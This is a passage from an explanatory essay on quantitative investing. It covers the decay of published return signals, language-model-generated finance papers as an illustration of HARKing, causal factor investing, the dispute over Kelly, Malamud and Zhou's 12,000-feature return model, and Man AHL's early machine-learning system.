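| Date of the split | Average date | Return before | Return after | Signals that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the original sample | February 2000 | 0.72% | 0.37% | 85% |
| Spread of high-speed internet | December 2004 | 0.71% | 0.31% | 88% |
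| Date that fits the returns best | March 2001 | 0.80% | 0.25% | 82% |

All three show nearly the same pattern. A typical signal's return varies by about 3.5 per cent from month to month, so its average over five years has a standard error of 3.5/√60, or about 0.45 per cent. A fall from 0.72 to 0.37 per cent is smaller than that, so it is impossible to tell in which five-year period a particular signal weakened.

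Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that published and mined returns fell at similar rates after the original period, which is some evidence against the idea that publicity hurt only the published group. If it had, the published signals should have done better than the mined ones in the years before their papers came out, when few investors could have read them. But the charts average returns over five years at a time, which would blur a brief lead.

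Tuck School of Business' *Finance Questions, Answered* describes how the finance professor Juhani Linnainmaa collected company records going back to 1918 to test modern trading rules on decades when nobody could have traded on the papers. Comparing the mined ratios with the published signals on those records would remove the effect of publicity.

The reason the published signals lost their lead matters a great deal for Lebron's rule. A trading firm keeps its explanations to itself, so if the signals lost their lead because they were made public, a private explanation could still be worth having. The reason matters little to someone deciding whether to trade a signal from a journal, because other investors can read the same journal.

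### Averages, famous signals and traders' reasons

An average over 173 signals could also hide a few very good explanations. The researchers took three of the signals economists have studied most and compared each with mined signals that had similar returns and t-statistics in the original period. Varma gives the results.

| Signal | Monthly return after the original period | Similar mined signals |
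|---|---|---|
| Cheapness (accounting value divided by market value) | 0.61% | 0.65% |
| Momentum | 0.72% | 0.52% |
| Small company size | 0.15% | 0.42% |

Momentum is the only one of the three that beat the mined ratios it was compared with, some of which used unpromising items like rental expense and depreciation. But its lead of 0.20 per cent a month could easily be luck, because momentum's returns are volatile. With the yearly volatility of 18.6 per cent from its original backtest, its average return over the 34 years from 1990 to 2023 has a standard error of about 0.27 per cent a month. Even a real lead would be weak evidence for the value of explanations, since momentum has no agreed explanation.

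The study's conclusions are also limited because, as Chen and colleagues point out, their published signals come from papers on stock returns that appeared between 1973 and 2016, and they tested each signal alone. A fund that combines hundreds of signals might benefit from theory in ways this comparison can't detect, for example in deciding which signals duplicate each other.

Academics and traders tend to want different things from an explanation. The researchers recorded what each paper argued, whether or not anyone had tested the argument against a rival, so many of the 139 explanations in the risk and mispricing groups may have been only stories. An economist can attribute a signal to investors' slow reactions without saying who those investors are or what would make them react faster. Sinclair, explaining month-end bond buying, names the funds that have to trade and predicts which months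 will be exceptions. The study did not separate out explanations that had passed such a test, and those explanations might do better than average.

On the other hand, most traders' explanations have had much less scrutiny than the published ones. Referees and editors spent years on those, and the signals they picked still didn't last noticeably better than the computer's. Chen advises trusting the numbers in such papers more than the text. An explanation that a trader comes up with in five minutes, after seeing a promising backtest and without a referee, seems to deserve even less trust. Traders do lose money when they are wrong, which may make them more careful than professors whose careers depend on publishing. Renaissance could probably check whether its explained signals did better, because its researchers knew which signals they could explain and the firm knows what each one earned.

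## Explanations written after the result, and causal tests

A language model can write in a minute or two the kind of explanation that used to take authors and referees years. *Artificial Intelligence–Powered (Finance) Scholarship* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Economic Literature* by the finance professors Robert Novy-Marx and Mihail Velikov, describes how they mined company accounts for signals that predict returns. For each signal that passed their screening, they had a language model write several complete papers, each with a different theory of why the signal works.

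### From 31,460 signals to 380 papers

The table shows how many signals passed each stage of the screen in an earlier version of the article, *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship* (Novy-Marx and Velikov, 2025). The tests use the usual 5 per cent threshold, and a signal had to pass each test to reach the next.

| Stage | Signals left |
|---|---|
| All combinations of accounting items | 31,460 |
| Without duplicates | 29,315 |
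| At least 30 stocks at any time | 25,852 |
| Data up to December 2023 | 19,834 |
| At least 30 years of data | 17,074 |
| Significant gap between the top and bottom tenths of stocks | 7,102 |
| Also significant between the top and bottom fifths | 1,249 |
| Also significant when New York Stock Exchange companies set the group boundaries | 808 |
| Also significant when large companies count for more | 640 |
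| Also significant after adjusting for six well-known factors | 183 |
| Also significant after allowing for the most similar published signals | 96 |

This is much stricter than a single backtest. For example, giving large companies more weight removes signals that work only among tiny companies, whose shares are expensive to trade. The final version of the study has 95 signals instead of 96.

The mining took about a day of computing in the earlier version, and the writing was faster. According to Penn State's *AI can mass-produce finance research papers indistinguishable from human work*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 wrote four papers on each of the 95 signals. All 380 took roughly 12 hours, or about two minutes per paper. Each had an abstract, introduction, results, conclusion and citations. An older model wrote the 288 papers in the earlier version, which all listed "I. M. Harking" as the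 author, and some of their citations were to research that doesn't exist.

The model's instructions for that version were to write about 300 words on "economic mechanisms linking the signal to returns", with citations for each claim, and to avoid speculating beyond the data. But they didn't include the option of finding no convincing mechanism.

Another model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had named the signals, and some of the names were wrong. It called the change in a company's common stock divided by its receivables "Inventory Adjusted Cash Flow", apparently because it misread "stock" as inventory. The signal includes neither inventories nor cash flow. The instructions for writing the introductions used these names, so a paper could easily have offered a theory about the wrong quantity.

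### Stories for either result

The first signal on the list is a company's current assets, such as cash, inventories and unpaid customer bills, divided by its earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation. GPT-3.5 Turbo named it "Operating Liquidity Margin". In the final version, Novy-Marx and Velikov had the model write four papers on every signal, each with a different explanation. One paper had to assume that investors are slow to take in information, a second had to start from companies' investment decisions, and a third from the risk that shares fall when people most need money to spend. The fourth could use any theory.

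The table applies the three prescribed theories to this signal and gives explanations for both possible results. These explanations are illustrations, not quotations from the generated papers.

| Theory | If companies with a high ratio earn higher returns | If they earn lower returns |
|---|---|---|
| Slow investors | Investors overlook how safe a company with plenty of cash is | Investors are slow to notice that unsold goods are piling up |
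| Companies' investment decisions | The company holds cash because investors demand a high return on new projects | The company has built up inventories because investors accept a low return |
| Risk to spending | Inventories lose value in recessions, so investors want extra pay for holding the shares | Cash protects the company in recessions, so investors accept less |

All six sound reasonable. An author who got the sign of the result wrong could correct it in the data section and swap one column for the other.

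### Why a fluent explanation adds nothing

HARKing, short for "hypothesising after the results are known", means inventing a hypothesis to fit a result and then presenting it as if it came first. The psychologist Norbert Kerr described it in 1998. The result can't count as a test of the hypothesis, because a different result would have led the author to write a different hypothesis.

Novy-Marx and Velikov think that explaining a result afterwards can be legitimate. Their example is Isaac Newton, who, according to legend, saw the apple fall before he thought of gravity. His theory also accounted for the tides and the motion of the planets, which he couldn't have inferred from a falling apple. They recommend judging an economic story partly by what it predicts beyond the original result, as Jegadeesh and Titman did when they checked what happened to momentum stocks in later years.

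An explanation that makes no new predictions is not evidence for a signal if worthless signals get explanations as often as real ones, as in the last row of the earlier table on Bayes' rule. A language model that has to produce a paper will explain every signal, whether real or worthless. If a reader thought a signal had a 60 per cent chance of being real before reading the paper, the explanation should not change that estimate.

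Even if all 95 signals are real, most of the explanations must be wrong or badly incomplete, because only one of the three prescribed theories can be the main reason for a given signal. So at least 190 of the 285 papers that use these theories give the wrong main reason.

The list of signals also suggests that there were far fewer than 95 separate effects to explain. In the 2025 version, 37 signals are the change in a company's common stock divided by some other item, and 22 are the change in its long-term debt issuance divided by another item. Investors already knew that companies issuing a lot of shares or debt tend to have low returns. Dozens of these signals may have the same cause, yet each got its own name and theories.

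The signals may still be real. The 95 survivors passed strict tests, and 7,102 of the 17,074 candidates passed the first test, when only about 850 would have passed by luck alone. But any one of the 95 could be false, because the tests all used the same history and the researchers had thousands of candidates to choose from. Returns since the end of 2023 could provide a fresh test of the 95 as a group, though three years is too short to judge most of them individually.

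The experiment showed that explanations now take very little effort to produce. It would have been more informative if the researchers had also given the model worthless signals, or real ones with the results reversed, and asked finance professors to distinguish those explanations from the ones for the real results. The professors probably would not have done well.

### Stating the reason before the test

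One remedy, which Sinclair also favours, is to ask for the reason first. *A Backtesting Protocol in the Era of Machine Learning* (Arnott, Harvey and Markowitz, 2018) recommends forming a hypothesis before anyone looks at the results, and says that a story written afterwards "is often flimsy". Rob Arnott manages investments at Research Affiliates, and Harry Markowitz founded modern portfolio theory.

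One of Harvey's ticker-letter portfolios illustrates the danger. It buys stocks with S as the third letter of their ticker and sells short those with U. It did well from 1963 to 1988 and even better from 1989 to 2015. It made nearly 6 per cent a year, gained almost 50 per cent during the financial crisis and rarely had to trade. Someone who found it in 1988 would have seen it hold up in 27 years of later data. This isn't surprising, because about one worthless signal in 1,000 passes two separate tests and there are thousands of possible ticker portfolios.

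The reason for the trade is only the first of the protocol's seven points. Arnott and his co-authors also want researchers to:

- count every variable and combination they try, since 20 variables can form 190 pairs;
- fix the sample and the treatment of extreme values in advance;
- stop calling data "out of sample" once they have changed a model to fit it;
- expect crowding, and resist adjusting a live model whenever it disappoints;
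- keep the model simple and try to interpret its predictions;
- reward good research even when it finds nothing.

Stating the reason first limits the number of candidates. If the reason also predicts the direction of the effect, only 2.5 per cent of worthless signals will pass instead of 5 per cent. But a language model could write 1,000 reasons and a computer could then test them all. About 25 worthless signals would pass, each with a reason stated before the test. Stating the reason first therefore does little to help unless researchers also count the failures, as the protocol requires.

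Outsiders also can't easily check whether the explanation or the result came first. Arnott and his co-authors admit that researchers already know how markets behaved in the past, so only live trading is a true test. The same problem applies to a language model trained on decades of financial history and research.

Their warning about signals without a prior reason is too strong for accounting data. They ridicule a mined ratio of a measure of debt issuance to the rent a company must pay four years later. But the mined ratios that Chen and colleagues studied, many of them just as odd, lasted about as well as signals with published explanations.

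### López de Prado's causal claims

Marcos López de Prado, who heads quantitative research at the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, a sovereign wealth fund, argues in *Causal Factor Investing* (López de Prado, 2023) that an explanation deserves trust when it has the form "X causes Y through mechanism M" and someone could show it to be false. Writing the explanation before seeing the result is not enough for him. Factor investing means buying stocks that share a characteristic, such as cheapness. He thinks nearly all research on it reports correlations without proposing such a mechanism.

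In one mechanism of this kind, market makers offer worse prices when orders are lopsided because they fear that the other side knows something they don't. López de Prado suggests testing this by looking at how market makers react to random spikes in the imbalance between buyers and sellers. If they didn't react, that would be evidence against the theory. None of the stories about current assets in the table above can be tested in this way until someone adds a prediction.

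Like Lebron's supporters, López de Prado expects that investors who know why a strategy works will see early that its edge is ending. Funds that buy cheap stocks lost heavily between late 2017 and early 2022, and he says their clients never got a clear explanation. In his view, nobody could explain the losses because nobody had established why the funds should have done well.

He also distinguishes two kinds of spurious finding. In one, the correlation is luck, which new data can reveal. In the other, the correlation is real, but the researcher has misread its cause by adjusting for the wrong variables, and no amount of data will fix that.

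### How the wrong control reverses an effect

Suppose a signal records whether a company launched a new product. A launch adds one point to next year's profit. Strong demand in the industry, which the researcher can't observe, also adds one point. The stock returns 1 per cent next year for each point of profit, and another 1 per cent if demand was strong, because investors expect the demand to continue.

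| Company | Launched a product | Demand | Profit | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Weak | 0 | 0% |
| B | No | Strong | 1 | 2% |
| C | Yes | Weak | 1 | 1% |
| D | Yes | Strong | 2 | 3% |

The two companies with a launch returned 2 per cent on average and the other two returned 1 per cent, which correctly shows that a launch adds 1 point. A researcher who controlled for profit, by comparing only companies with the same profit, would get the wrong answer. Only B and C have the same profit, and C, which had the launch, returned 1 point less. C needed its new product to reach a profit of 1, while B reached it through strong demand, which also raised its return directly.

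The two regressions are:

return = 1 + 1 × launch

return = 2 × profit − 1 × launch

The first model accounts for 20 per cent of the variation in returns and the second for all of it. A researcher who picks the model with the better fit will pick the second, which gets the direction of a launch's effect wrong. A trader who believed that model, and bought A and B while selling C and D short, would lose 1 per cent on average.

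López de Prado ran a larger version with random noise and 5,000 observations. The true effect in his equations is +1, but controlling for the wrong variable gives an estimate of −0.5, even though the share of variation the model accounts for rises from about 14 to 78 per cent.

Researchers do need to control for some other variables. Hot weather increases both ice cream sales and drownings, so a study of whether ice cream causes drowning should compare days with the same weather. Weather is a confounder, a common cause of both. Profit in the example is a collider, because both the launch and demand affect it. The data alone often can't show whether a variable is a confounder or a collider, so the researcher has to draw a causal graph, with arrows from causes to effects, and defend it.

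*Causality and Factor Investing* (López de Prado and Zoonekynd, 2025) searches 85 commercial risk models from Barra for real examples and lists 26 cases in which adding a collider reverses the sign of an estimate. In Chile, for example, the estimated effect of growth on earnings yield changes from +0.08 to −0.03. The 26 cases include both long-term and short-term versions of each model, with identical figures, so only 13 are distinct. Some of the estimates are also tiny. An algorithm inferred the direction of the causal arrows from the data, so which estimate is correct depends on whether the algorithm was right.

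### Prediction without the right cause

The example has a weakness as an argument about trading. The trader doesn't know next year's profit when buying, so anyone who uses only the information available at the time couldn't make this mistake. If the profit were known in advance, the "wrong" model would be the better one, because buying B and selling C short would earn 1 per cent whatever a product launch causes.

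López de Prado accepts that biased estimates wouldn't be a problem in a purely predictive model, which might still be profitable, and he writes that investors who only want predictions should use machine learning. He objects to using such estimates to decide which risks to hold. This concession is important because Renaissance's work was mostly prediction.

Causes still matter to a forecaster when conditions change. Suppose investors stop paying extra for strong demand, so that B returns 1 per cent and D returns 2. Companies with a launch still beat the others by 1 point. But B and C now have the same return, so the estimate that controls for profit rises from −1 to zero, though nothing about product launches has changed. López de Prado thinks errors like this may be why some factors seem to work in one decade and not in the next.

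A causal graph can also be an explanation made up after the result. *Rethinking Beta* (2025) sets out seven possible graphs for why a stock moves with the market. In one, the same economic news moves both, and in another, the stock is so large that it moves the index. A researcher could choose whichever graph suits the result, and a language model could draw all seven. López de Prado replies that a graph at least makes the assumptions visible, so that rivals can design a test. He and Zoonekynd also want researchers to report how strong a missing confounder would have to be to reverse their result. These are good reasons to ask for a graph, but trust has to be based on the results of the tests.

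A contributor to CFA Institute's *Backtests, Causality, and Model Risk in Quantitative Investing* (2026) accepts much of the argument for causal modeling but thinks correlations are still useful when nobody can observe the causes or has time to model them. The contributor adds that studying markets changes them. People who trade on a signal change the prices it predicts, so even a correct mechanism may not last, as the funds that crowded into reversal trades discovered in August 2007.

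### Whether causal methods earn more

There is little evidence so far that causal methods improve post-sample returns. The clearest test is Joshua Muthu's *Portfolio Optimisation with Causal Networks* (2026). He took a standard method that divides money among groups of related stocks and replaced the usual correlations with causal graphs that an algorithm found in past returns. He tested this on 99 large US companies from 2007 to 2024, using four lengths of past data.

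The change in the Sharpe ratio after trading costs ranged from −0.017 to +0.013, and none of the differences was significant. The test would probably have detected a gain of about 0.05. The direction of the arrows seemed to help slightly, but Muthu got the same benefit without a graph by removing the market's overall movement from the data. The causal version was ahead from January 2025 to August 2026, but that period included only 19 monthly adjustments. According to Muthu's summary, an earlier study by Howard, Lohre and Mudde also found that causal networks beat correlations in some respects but not consistently.

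López de Prado could fairly object that a graph produced by an algorithm isn't a tested mechanism. Muthu's result is evidence against the hope that causal software alone will raise returns, but it has much less bearing on a trader who has found out why a particular group of funds has to sell.

Supporters have mostly shown that the existing approach does badly. López de Prado and two colleagues cite an index combining several popular factors, which had a Sharpe ratio of 0.22 from May 2007, according to CXO Advisory's *Failure of Non-causal Factor Strategies*. Over about 17 years, that gives a t-statistic of roughly 0.9, so the index may have had no edge. Wrong controls could explain the low ratio, but so could luck in the original research or too many investors buying the same stocks. CXO Advisory notes that the argument is conceptual, not a trading test.

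Causal methods may be more useful for estimating trading costs. When a trader buys on good news, the price rises partly because of the purchase and partly because of the news. In simulations for *Market Impact Estimation via Causal Foundation Models* (2026), a causal model separated these effects with less bias than standard methods when they overlapped heavily. Better cost estimates could raise profits, but these estimates were not used in trading.

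Some mined accounting ratios kept predicting returns even though nobody had drawn a causal graph for them. Ranking stocks by a single ratio uses no control variables, so the researchers didn't need a graph to avoid controlling for a collider.

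## The dispute over very large models of stock returns

Anyone can see what a single mined ratio measures, even if nobody knows why it predicts returns. The model that Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022) used to forecast the US stock market in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* isn't as easy to interpret, because it has 12,000 coefficients. They fitted it to only 12 months of returns at a time, yet they report that large models are better than small ones at timing the market, that is, at holding more shares before good months and fewer before bad ones. They advise an analyst to use "the largest approximating model that she can compute".

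Many quantitative traders believe instead that complicated models pick up too much noise. The *Journal of Finance* published the paper in 2024. Bryan Kelly also works at AQR, the quantitative firm whose stock holdings overlapped with Renaissance's in 2007. A year after publication, Bloomberg's *AQR’s ‘Hard to Believe’ Study Spurs Clash Over AI Use for Quants* (2025) described an argument over the paper among traders and academics. Brown (2025), in *Wall Street Is Too Complex to Be Left to Humans*, mentions at least six papers that challenged the findings. The model is inscrutable, but its makers shared their code and data, so the critics could run it themselves.

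### How the model makes a forecast

The model starts from 15 ordinary predictors. Fourteen come from a well-known 2008 study by Amit Goyal and Ivo Welch, and include dividends relative to prices, interest rates and inflation. The last is the market's return in the previous month. Goyal and Welch had concluded that such predictors would not have helped an investor to time the market. Kelly and colleagues used them as follows:

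1. Draw 15 random numbers from a bell curve, multiply each predictor by one of them, add up the results and double the total.
2. Take the sine and the cosine of that total. These are two "random features". Repeat with new random numbers until there are 12,000 features.
3. Fit a regression that predicts the market's monthly return from the features, using only the last 12 months.
4. Apply the fitted coefficients to the current features to forecast next month's return, and hold an amount of the market in proportion to the forecast.
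5. Move forward a month and repeat the last two steps.

For example, if two predictors are 0.5 and −0.2 and their random numbers are 1 and −0.5, the total is 0.6, which doubles to 1.2. The two features are then sin(1.2) = 0.93 and cos(1.2) = 0.36. Because sines and cosines are curved, a regression on thousands of them can represent complicated relationships, such as inflation mattering only when interest rates are low. The random numbers stay fixed, and the model learns only the coefficients.

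Ordinary regression chooses the coefficients that make the squared errors as small as possible. Ridge regression also penalises large coefficients, so it minimises:

average squared error + z × sum of squared coefficients

A higher z gives smaller coefficients and more cautious forecasts. In the "ridgeless" version, z is almost zero, so the model fits the last 12 returns perfectly. Of all the sets of coefficients that do this, it uses the one with the smallest sum of squares.

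### Why 12,000 coefficients need not ruin a forecast

Leinweber's ninth-degree polynomial also fitted its data perfectly, and it forecast a stock index of minus 64,311. But it had ten coefficients for ten yearly values, so only one set of coefficients could fit. With 12,000 coefficients and 12 months of data, infinitely many sets fit, and the ridgeless model uses the one with the smallest coefficients overall, which can make its forecasts much less extreme.

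A smaller example shows why this helps. Suppose there is only one past month, with a return of 2 per cent, and every feature is either +1 or −1. The ridgeless model spreads the 2 per cent evenly over the features, so its next forecast is:

forecast = 2% × average of (old feature × new feature)

If the two months have nothing in common, the products are +1 or −1 at random. With a single feature, the forecast is then 2 or −2 per cent, a large forecast with no basis. With 12,000 features, the products nearly cancel, and the forecast is typically about 0.02 per cent in either direction. If the two months are identical, the average is 1 and the forecast is 2 per cent. So the large model forecasts a return close to zero unless conditions resemble the past, in which case it repeats the past return.

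The worst size for a model is about one feature per observation. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, give a formula for the error that a ridgeless model adds when its features are worthless and unrelated to each other. It applies when there are more features than observations:

added error variance = noise variance / (features per observation − 1)

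With 15 features and 12 months there are 1.25 features per observation, so the model adds four times the variance of the noise. With 12,000 features it adds about a thousandth. Statisticians call this double descent, because the error falls, rises to a peak and then falls again as the model grows. But the formula shows only that a very large model can do little harm, and to make money the model must also find a real pattern in returns.

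### The reported performance

Kelly and colleagues tested the model on US returns up to 2020. They averaged the results over 1,000 sets of random numbers and compared them with those of ordinary linear models that used the 15 predictors directly. The table gives their results for the 12-month window. The information ratio is like a Sharpe ratio, but counts only the return that doesn't come from moving with the market.

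| Model | Sharpe ratio | Information ratio | Worst month, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 predictors, almost no penalty | −0.11 | −0.16 | 98.5 |
| 15 predictors, heavy penalty | 0.46 | 0.33 | 2.4 |
| 12,000 features, heavy penalty | 0.47 | 0.31 | 1.2 |

The first model has close to one predictor per month of data, so it did as badly as the theory suggests. The other two performed almost the same, and at this window the penalty seems to matter much more than the number of features. The evidence for the large model is stronger with five years of data, where its information ratio was 0.25, compared with 0.10 for the penalised small model. Its worst month was also milder, and its information ratio was 0.27 with the penalised small model as the benchmark (t = 2.5).

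The strategy's Sharpe ratio of 0.47 is below the 0.51 that Guo and colleagues report for simply holding the market, so the strategy would have been useful mainly as an addition to a market holding. Combining the two in the best proportions would have given a Sharpe ratio of about √(0.51² + 0.31²), or 0.60.

The strategy also cut its holdings before 14 of the 15 recessions in the test period. The abstract of an early version of *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* attributes the gains largely to the models' "remarkable ability to predict recessions".

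It is surprising that a model could learn this from 12 months of data, because some of the predictors hardly change in a year. Kelly and colleagues answered that the model relies mostly on the predictors that change quickly. Its performance fell most when they left out last month's market return, followed by the returns on long-term government bonds and a measure based on corporate bond returns.

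### How Nagel took the model apart

Kelly and colleagues thank Stefan Nagel, the University of Chicago finance professor who edited their paper for the journal, for pointing out that the model's forecasts will resemble momentum if the predictors barely move during the window. Momentum here means holding more of the market after it has risen, instead of ranking stocks against each other. The team tested for this resemblance and concluded that momentum was not the main cause of their strategy's returns. It accounted for only 17 per cent of the variation in those returns, and the strategy still made 5.8 per cent a year that momentum didn't explain (t = 3.0).

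Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, came back to the question with a more exact description of what the model does. In the one-month example above, the forecast was the past return multiplied by the similarity between two months. With 12 past months, it is a weighted sum of their returns:

forecast = w₁ × latest return + w₂ × the one before + … + w₁₂ × oldest return

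The weights depend on how similar the current month is to each past month, and how similar the past months are to each other. With thousands of random features, similarity comes very close to a simple formula:

similarity = exp(−2 × distance²)

The distance is how far apart the 15 predictors were in the two months. Identical months have a similarity of 1, and very different ones have a similarity near zero. The 12,000 features are therefore unnecessary. Nagel computed forecasts from the 15 predictors and this formula, with a small adjustment for the way Kelly and colleagues rescale their features. His forecasts had a correlation of 0.93 with the original ones.

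Suppose the window is three months instead of 12. Predictors such as the dividend yield move slowly, so months that are close together tend to be more alike. Say the similarity is 0.6 for months one apart, 0.5 for months two apart and 0.4 for months three apart. The weights then solve three equations:

w₁ + 0.6w₂ + 0.5w₃ = 0.6

0.6w₁ + w₂ + 0.6w₃ = 0.5

0.5w₁ + 0.6w₂ + w₃ = 0.4

The numbers on the right measure how similar the current month is to each past month. Those on the left measure how similar the past months are to one another, which keeps the model from counting nearly identical months twice. The solution gives a weight of 0.46 to the latest return, 0.19 to the one before and 0.06 to the oldest. If the market returned 2 per cent last month, −1 per cent the month before and 3 per cent the month before that, the forecast is about 0.9 per cent.

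If the predictors had been more volatile, so that every squared distance doubled, the similarities would fall to 0.36, 0.25 and 0.16, and the weights to 0.30, 0.13 and 0.04. The same three returns would then give a forecast of only 0.6 per cent. So the model holds more of the market after it has risen, gives recent months more weight, and takes smaller positions when the predictors are volatile. Nagel calls this volatility-timed momentum.

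The weights are fixed before the returns enter the calculation, so they would be 0.46, 0.19 and 0.06 even in a market where gains were usually followed by losses. This would matter less with decades of data, because the months most like the present might then be in the 1950s and 1980s, and what the market did after them could be informative. In a 12-month window, the most similar months are usually the latest ones.

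Nagel then wrote a rule that fits on one line:

position = 0.05 / (average variance of the predictors) × (12/78 × latest return + 11/78 × the one before + … + 1/78 × oldest return)

The simple rule's information ratio was 0.39, compared with 0.26 for the ridgeless version of the large model. Controlling for the rule's returns removed about two-thirds of the large model's advantage over the market and reduced its t-statistic from 2.4 to 0.9. The rule also cut its holdings before recessions, without forecasting them, because it holds less whenever the predictors become volatile.

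### Did the model learn anything?

The similarity between the two strategies could mean that the large model had discovered volatility-timed momentum in the data. To check this, Nagel added an artificial component to the market's returns so that gains tended to be followed by losses. A model that learns from returns should then have stopped buying after gains. The large model kept buying after gains and lost money, with an information ratio of −0.19. The loss was just short of statistically significant (t = −1.8), but a model that was learning should at least not have bet in the wrong direction.

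He also ran the reverse test, keeping the real returns and scrambling the predictors. He randomly flipped the direction of each predictor's monthly surprises but kept their size. Rising inflation might become falling inflation, for instance, but a turbulent month stayed turbulent. This should have destroyed much of the predictors' information about future returns, but the information ratio fell only from 0.26 to 0.23.

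A third argument is that little can be learned from 12 observations. Nagel calculated that, with 12,000 predictors and the amount of noise Kelly and colleagues assume in their theoretical examples, the highest expected yearly Sharpe ratio for a ridgeless model is about 0.02. Even with no noise, it would be only about 0.10. These limits assume unrelated predictors, whereas the real features all come from the same 15 variables, so the limits may be too low for the actual model. The two experiments are more convincing because they used the model itself.

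In a separate study of individual stocks, Kelly, Malamud and two colleagues got better results from 30 years of data than from one year. Nagel thinks the large model in that study may really be learning, since it can compare each stock with thousands of others over several decades.

### The reply and the later papers

In their reply, *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly and Malamud (2025) maintain that the criticisms "have little bearing" on their theory or results. In their own scrambling test, they gave the model artificial predictors that changed as slowly as the real ones. The model lost its forecasting ability, which shouldn't have happened if slow-moving predictors were all it needed.

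Nagel replies that their artificial predictors had constant volatility, so the model could no longer adjust its bets to volatility. His own test kept the volatility, and the profits survived. Together, the two tests suggest that most of the useful information was in the predictors' volatility. Nagel concedes that his scrambling can't rule out a real relationship between that volatility and later returns. But even if the relationship is real, the model may not have learned it from 12 months of data, and the experiment with reversed returns suggests that it didn't.

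Kelly and Malamud also object that Nagel devised his rule after seeing their model, so it summarizes their discovery and is not an older strategy that they failed to beat. This is a fair objection to treating the rule as a rival strategy that investors could have used all along. It is less effective against Nagel's explanation of the model, because he used that explanation to correctly predict the results of two new experiments. Novy-Marx and Velikov ask for this kind of test when someone explains a result afterwards.

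Other critics questioned how Kelly and colleagues had measured performance. Jonathan Berk pointed out that the published Sharpe ratios are averages over 1,000 separate strategies, which isn't the same as the Sharpe ratio of something an investor could have traded. According to Nagel, Daniel Buncic found that the advantage of larger models disappears if the 1,000 forecasts are averaged first. Kelly and Malamud reply that an average of many small models is in effect a large model. They may be right, but their reply makes their claim harder to refute, because good results from small models can then count in favor of complexity.

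Researchers also disagree less about the benefits of extreme size than one might expect from the use of 12,000 features. *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (2025) repeats the procedure with 600 features for 12 months of data, on the grounds that the measured benefits of complexity run out at about 50 features per observation.

In August 2026, Guo and colleagues proposed an even simpler comparison, the plain average of the last 12 monthly returns. The original regression has no intercept, the constant that lets a model forecast the average return when its features are uninformative. Kelly and Malamud had defended leaving it out because the average monthly return is close to zero. But the model uses returns divided by their recent volatility, which average 0.16, with a t-statistic of 5. When Guo and colleagues added an intercept, the large model became almost the same as the plain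 average, with a correlation of 0.97 between the two strategies' returns. The table gives their Sharpe ratios.

| Period | Large model with intercept | Average of last 12 months | Holding the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1931–1974 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| 1975–2020 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| 1931–2020 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.51 |

They also gave the model predictors from other, randomly chosen periods, so it might forecast 1990 returns with economic data from 1950. About two-thirds of these mismatched versions had a higher Sharpe ratio than the real one, though the differences were tiny.

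These results are strong evidence that the predictors added very little to the corrected model, but weaker evidence that they added little to the published one. Without the intercept, the correlation with the plain average is only 0.50, and the part of the return that neither the average nor the market explains has a t-statistic of 1.8, which is below the usual threshold but close enough that the published model may have captured something more. Nagel's rule, which takes volatility into account, probably describes that model better than the plain average does.

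The method has had mixed results outside the stock market. In *Virtue or Mirage?*, a Federal Reserve paper, Kılıç (2026) tried it on the exchange rates of eight currencies against the dollar. It did much better than ordinary regression when the training window was short, where ordinary regression is weakest. But Kılıç also compared it with a forecast that exchange rates will stay where they are, and set out to explain why complexity fails. Kelly still favors bigger models. According to Hedge Fund Alpha's *AQR’s Bryan Kelly On The Virtue Of Complexity*, he opened a 2026 conference by quoting the statistician George Box's advice to use the smallest adequate model, then argued for bigger ones.

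### The same backtest after the explanation

Nagel's analysis left the backtest largely unchanged but altered what it was evidence for. At first the returns seemed to show that a very large model could learn from a single year of data how the economy was affecting share prices. A trader who believed this would have expected the model, which is refitted every month, to adapt if momentum stopped working.

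If Nagel is right, the same returns are evidence only that one fixed rule made money between about 1930 and 2020. The rule will keep buying after gains whether or not this still works, so a trader should judge it like any other momentum strategy. Its recent record is poor, since almost all the gains of both the large model and Nagel's rule came before the 1970s. Kelly and colleagues had reported that the model performed about half as well after 1975, but a reader who thought it was learning could have attributed this to a difficult period. If the rule is fixed, 45 years of weak results suggest that it has become less profitable or stopped working.

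This is a good argument for trying to work out how an opaque model makes its predictions, even when its backtest looks fine. Nagel found the problem with experiments that needed only a computer and the original data. Post-sample returns would eventually have revealed it too, but at a Sharpe ratio below 0.5 this could have taken decades.

Most models would be harder to analyze. Kelly and colleagues describe theirs as a two-layer neural network whose first layer is random and fixed. Only the second layer is trained, and training it is a linear regression, so Nagel could use ordinary algebra. In a network that trains all its layers, the measure of similarity changes with the data, and there may be no such short formula.

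Lebron would probably still not be satisfied, because Nagel explained how the model turns past returns into a forecast, but not why buying after gains in calm periods should have been profitable or who took the other side of those trades. Nagel calls the good historical performance of volatility-timed momentum a coincidence.

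## Funds that trade on machine learning: Man AHL, Numerai and AQR

A trading firm that can't analyze its model the way Nagel did still has to decide whether to trade on it. Man AHL, Numerai and AQR have all traded on models they couldn't fully explain.

### Man AHL's quarantined system

Man AHL is the computer-driven trading unit of Man Group, a London hedge fund company. Around 2012 its engineers built a machine-learning system that found profitable strategies people had missed, at least in simulations. Man usually moved its most promising ideas from testing to trading with real money within weeks, but executives held this system back because the engineers couldn't explain why it made its trades. According to Bloomberg's *The Massive Hedge Fund Betting on AI* (2017), Luke Ellis, who later became chief executive, thought clients would want to know why the system had lost some of their money,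 as it was bound to do eventually.

In 2014 Nick Granger, a portfolio manager with a doctorate in mathematical logic, gave the system a small part of a portfolio he ran, then more, then more again. It made money at each step. By 2015 machine learning was producing about half the profits of AHL Dimension, one of Man's biggest funds, from only a small share of its assets.

Three profitable steps are only moderate evidence of an edge. If each step lasted six months, a system with no edge would make money in all three 12.5 per cent of the time, and a system with a Sharpe ratio of 1 would do so about 44 per cent of the time. An operator who started out 25 per cent sure of the edge should be about 54 per cent sure afterwards. The main benefit of starting small is that it limits losses. If the system has 1 per cent of a portfolio and loses a third of that money, the portfolio loses only 0.33 per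 cent.

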